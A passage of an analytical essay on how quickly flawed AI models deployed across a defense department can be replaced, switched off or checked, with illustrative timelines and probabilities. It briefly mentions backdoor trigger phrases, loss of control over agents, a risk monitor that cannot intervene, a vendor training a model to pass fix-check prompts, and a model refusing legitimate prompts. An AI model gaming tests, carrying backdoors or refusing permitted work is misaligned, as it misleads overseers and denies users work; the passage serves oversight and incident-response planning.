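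Two recent works propose rebuilding incident response for AI. *AI Security Priorities* calls current practice fragmented and sometimes improvised, and proposes separate playbooks for regulators, model providers and the organizations that use the models. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that responders examine prompts, outputs, tool permissions and decision-making authority as well as the model. It also calls for a way to keep working manually.

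These positions are compatible. The department's audits are evidence about procedure, such as who receives an order, who keeps an inventory and who checks the work. The critics mainly question whether there will be anything safe to install. The patch record can't show this, because in most of the audited cases a patch already existed.

### Three cases

Replacing every copy takes as long as the steps that all sites share, plus the time the slowest site needs afterward. The following cases show how much this total depends on where the copies are. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions.

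Someone reports a fault on day 0. Officials take 5 days to confirm it and issue an order, and testers take 15 days to check a replacement. From there the cases differ:

- **One hosted model with many users.** The host takes 5 days to approve and install the new version.
- **Copies in 40 enclaves.** Each enclave has its own authorizing official. It has a 95 percent chance of finishing in 10 days, and otherwise takes 90.
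- **A copy on a disconnected ship.** The ship left port on day 0 and returns on day 210. It can receive short messages but not a new model, which takes 2 days to install in port.

If no safe version is ready, retraining adds 60 days before the tests. An order to switch the model off takes one day to carry out, or 10 in a slow enclave.

| | Replaced, safe version ready | Replaced after retraining | Switched off |
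|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Day 25 | Day 85 | Day 6 |
| Most of the 40 enclaves | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 6 |
| A slow enclave | Day 110 | Day 170 | Day 15 |
| Ship | Day 212 | Day 212 | Day 6 |

The number of users hardly affects how fast a hosted model can be replaced, since a hundred thousand people can move to the new version at the same moment, though some will have to rewrite their prompts. Late patches on thousands of separate machines therefore don't predict that speed well, but late approvals are still relevant.

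The enclaves are the closest match to the patch record. Each has its own administrators and its own official, and each could be overlooked. Most finish on day 30, but the department isn't finished until every enclave is.

On the ship, the voyage accounts for nearly all the delay. Retraining adds none, because the new version would be ready on day 80 and would then wait 130 days for the ship to dock. Retraining would delay the replacement only if it took longer than 190 days. Switching the model off would be much faster, because the order fits in a one-line message, while a new model may be too large to send over the ship's link. But the crew would then work without the model for about 200 days, and the captain might object.

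### Forty sites and one deadline

Suppose the deadline for the 40 enclaves is day 30. If each meets it with probability 0.95 and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all of them do is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, two enclaves would be late. For a 95 percent chance that all 40 finish on time, each would need to be about 99.87 percent reliable, or fail about once in 780 attempts.

Delays are often related. All 40 enclaves would be late if the installer failed on hardware they all use, or if the central testing team ran out of staff. In the table, each enclave's chance of being late stays at 5 percent, but the share of that risk that comes from a single shared cause varies.

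| Chance that a shared cause delays all 40 | Chance that all 40 meet the deadline |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 13 percent |
| 2 percent | 28 percent |
| 4 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent (no local delays) | 95 percent |

The third row assumes the shared cause occurs 4 percent of the time. Each enclave must then be on time in 0.95 ÷ 0.96, or about 99 percent, of the remaining cases, so the chance that all 40 are on time is 0.96 × (0.95 ÷ 0.96)⁴⁰, which is 0.63.

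Every row has an average of two late enclaves. If the delays are unrelated, a few enclaves are usually late, but if they share a cause, usually none are late and occasionally all 40 are. Shared delays are easier to manage in one respect, because headquarters will notice if every site is late, whereas one forgotten enclave can go unnoticed for months.

The audits describe both local causes, such as an official signing a plan late, and causes that affect every site, such as a policy that nobody enforces. They don't show how common each kind is, and the 95 percent figure has no basis in audit data. The prediction that some copies would be missed is therefore reasonable for 40 separately run sites, but the 13 percent figure shouldn't be quoted as an estimate.

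### One missed copy and one unpatched machine

An attacker looks for the weakest machine. If 39 of 40 connected servers have a patch, the attacker can break into the last one and may reach the others from there. Patching those 39 might therefore lower the risk only slightly.

A model that makes accidental errors is different because the harm grows with use. Suppose 40 copies each answer 500 questions a day and get 1 answer in 1,000 badly wrong, for a total of 20 bad answers a day. Replacing 39 copies reduces that to one bad answer every two days. This removes 97.5 percent of the harm, so a missed copy is usually less serious than an unpatched server.

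There are exceptions. If the copies aren't equally important, the one that remains might be the one a ship's crew relies on to identify threats. A model's mistakes can also spread beyond its own users if it writes software or adds entries to a shared database. And if an attacker knows a hidden phrase that makes the model misbehave, the fault is an ordinary security vulnerability, and the attacker will look for the last copy still in use.

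The harm also depends on what the model can do. In March 2026 Kahn described the military's Claude as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, Scientific American reported. It sat on top of other software and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon, so a bad answer had to mislead a person before it could do damage. That may be changing, since a department task force was teaching sailors to build AI agents by July, according to Vincent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* addresses situations where people lose control of an agent altogether. In that case, a single remaining copy could be worse than an unpatched server because it could do harm without an attacker.

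### A plan of action for bad judgment

A plan of action must include a repair, a date and interim protection, all of which are harder to supply when the fault is in a model's judgment.

If a model plays down reports from a certain kind of source, the unit can write in its plan that it will install a corrected version, but only the vendor can make one, and the vendor may not know how. The date in the plan would be a guess about when the vendor's research will succeed. Lohn and Hoffman compare such systems to old software that its maker no longer supports, which users continue to run at their own risk.

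Protecting users in the meantime is also difficult. A firewall can keep attackers away from a flawed server without affecting its ordinary users, but the ordinary users of a flawed model are the ones at risk. The unit could forbid certain tasks, run a second model as a check or have people review the answers. But if a unit produces 200 summaries a day and each takes three minutes to check against the original, review takes 10 hours a day, and switching the model off may be less of a burden.

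Then the unit has to show that the repair worked. A scanner can confirm that an enclave has the new version of the weights, but not that the new version judges sources fairly. Lohn and Hoffman expect security teams to need working examples of the fault to try on each system. A good plan would require the unit to save the prompts that exposed the problem, run them on the replacement and add similar ones, because the vendor may have trained the model to pass the originals. Each unit that has adjusted the model to its own work would need to run the tests, since one adjusted copy may have a fault that another lacks.

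A plan containing only the words "awaiting vendor update" would meet none of these needs. An official could still sign it, and auditors have already found approved plans whose protections nobody had verified.

### Whether a unit would notice or report the fault

The times in all three cases start when someone reports the fault, so they exclude the time taken to detect it. A scanner can find a missing patch without help from the machine's users, but detecting a model's bad judgment depends largely on users because no scanner can find it in the same way.

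Users quickly notice when a model refuses to work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that its commercial version of Claude was refusing some prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked promptly with its partners and the government to correct them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. An important fact missing from a smooth summary is much harder to notice, because the reader would have to check the original report.

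The military's version of Claude records risk scores, but they wouldn't fill this gap. The monitor that produces them can't intervene, and a score for the prompt doesn't show whether the answer was correct.

A rough calculation shows how long a quiet fault might last. Suppose again that a copy answers 500 questions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 badly wrong, and that users check 1 answer in 20 against the original and recognize the error half the time. They would catch one bad answer for every 40,000 answers given, or one every 80 days on average at a single enclave. Across 40 enclaves, someone would catch one every two days. Pooling the reports could therefore save more time than any improvement in installation. It would also help officials see a pattern, since a user who catches one mistake will probably correct it and move on.

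Users may have reasons not to report the faults they find. One official told Vincent about ordering staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, but staff under such an order might hesitate to call the tool unreliable. A unit that reports a serious fault also risks losing a model it depends on. The finance agency had much less at stake, and its own records showed that hundreds of its machines lacked patches, yet it reported full compliance.
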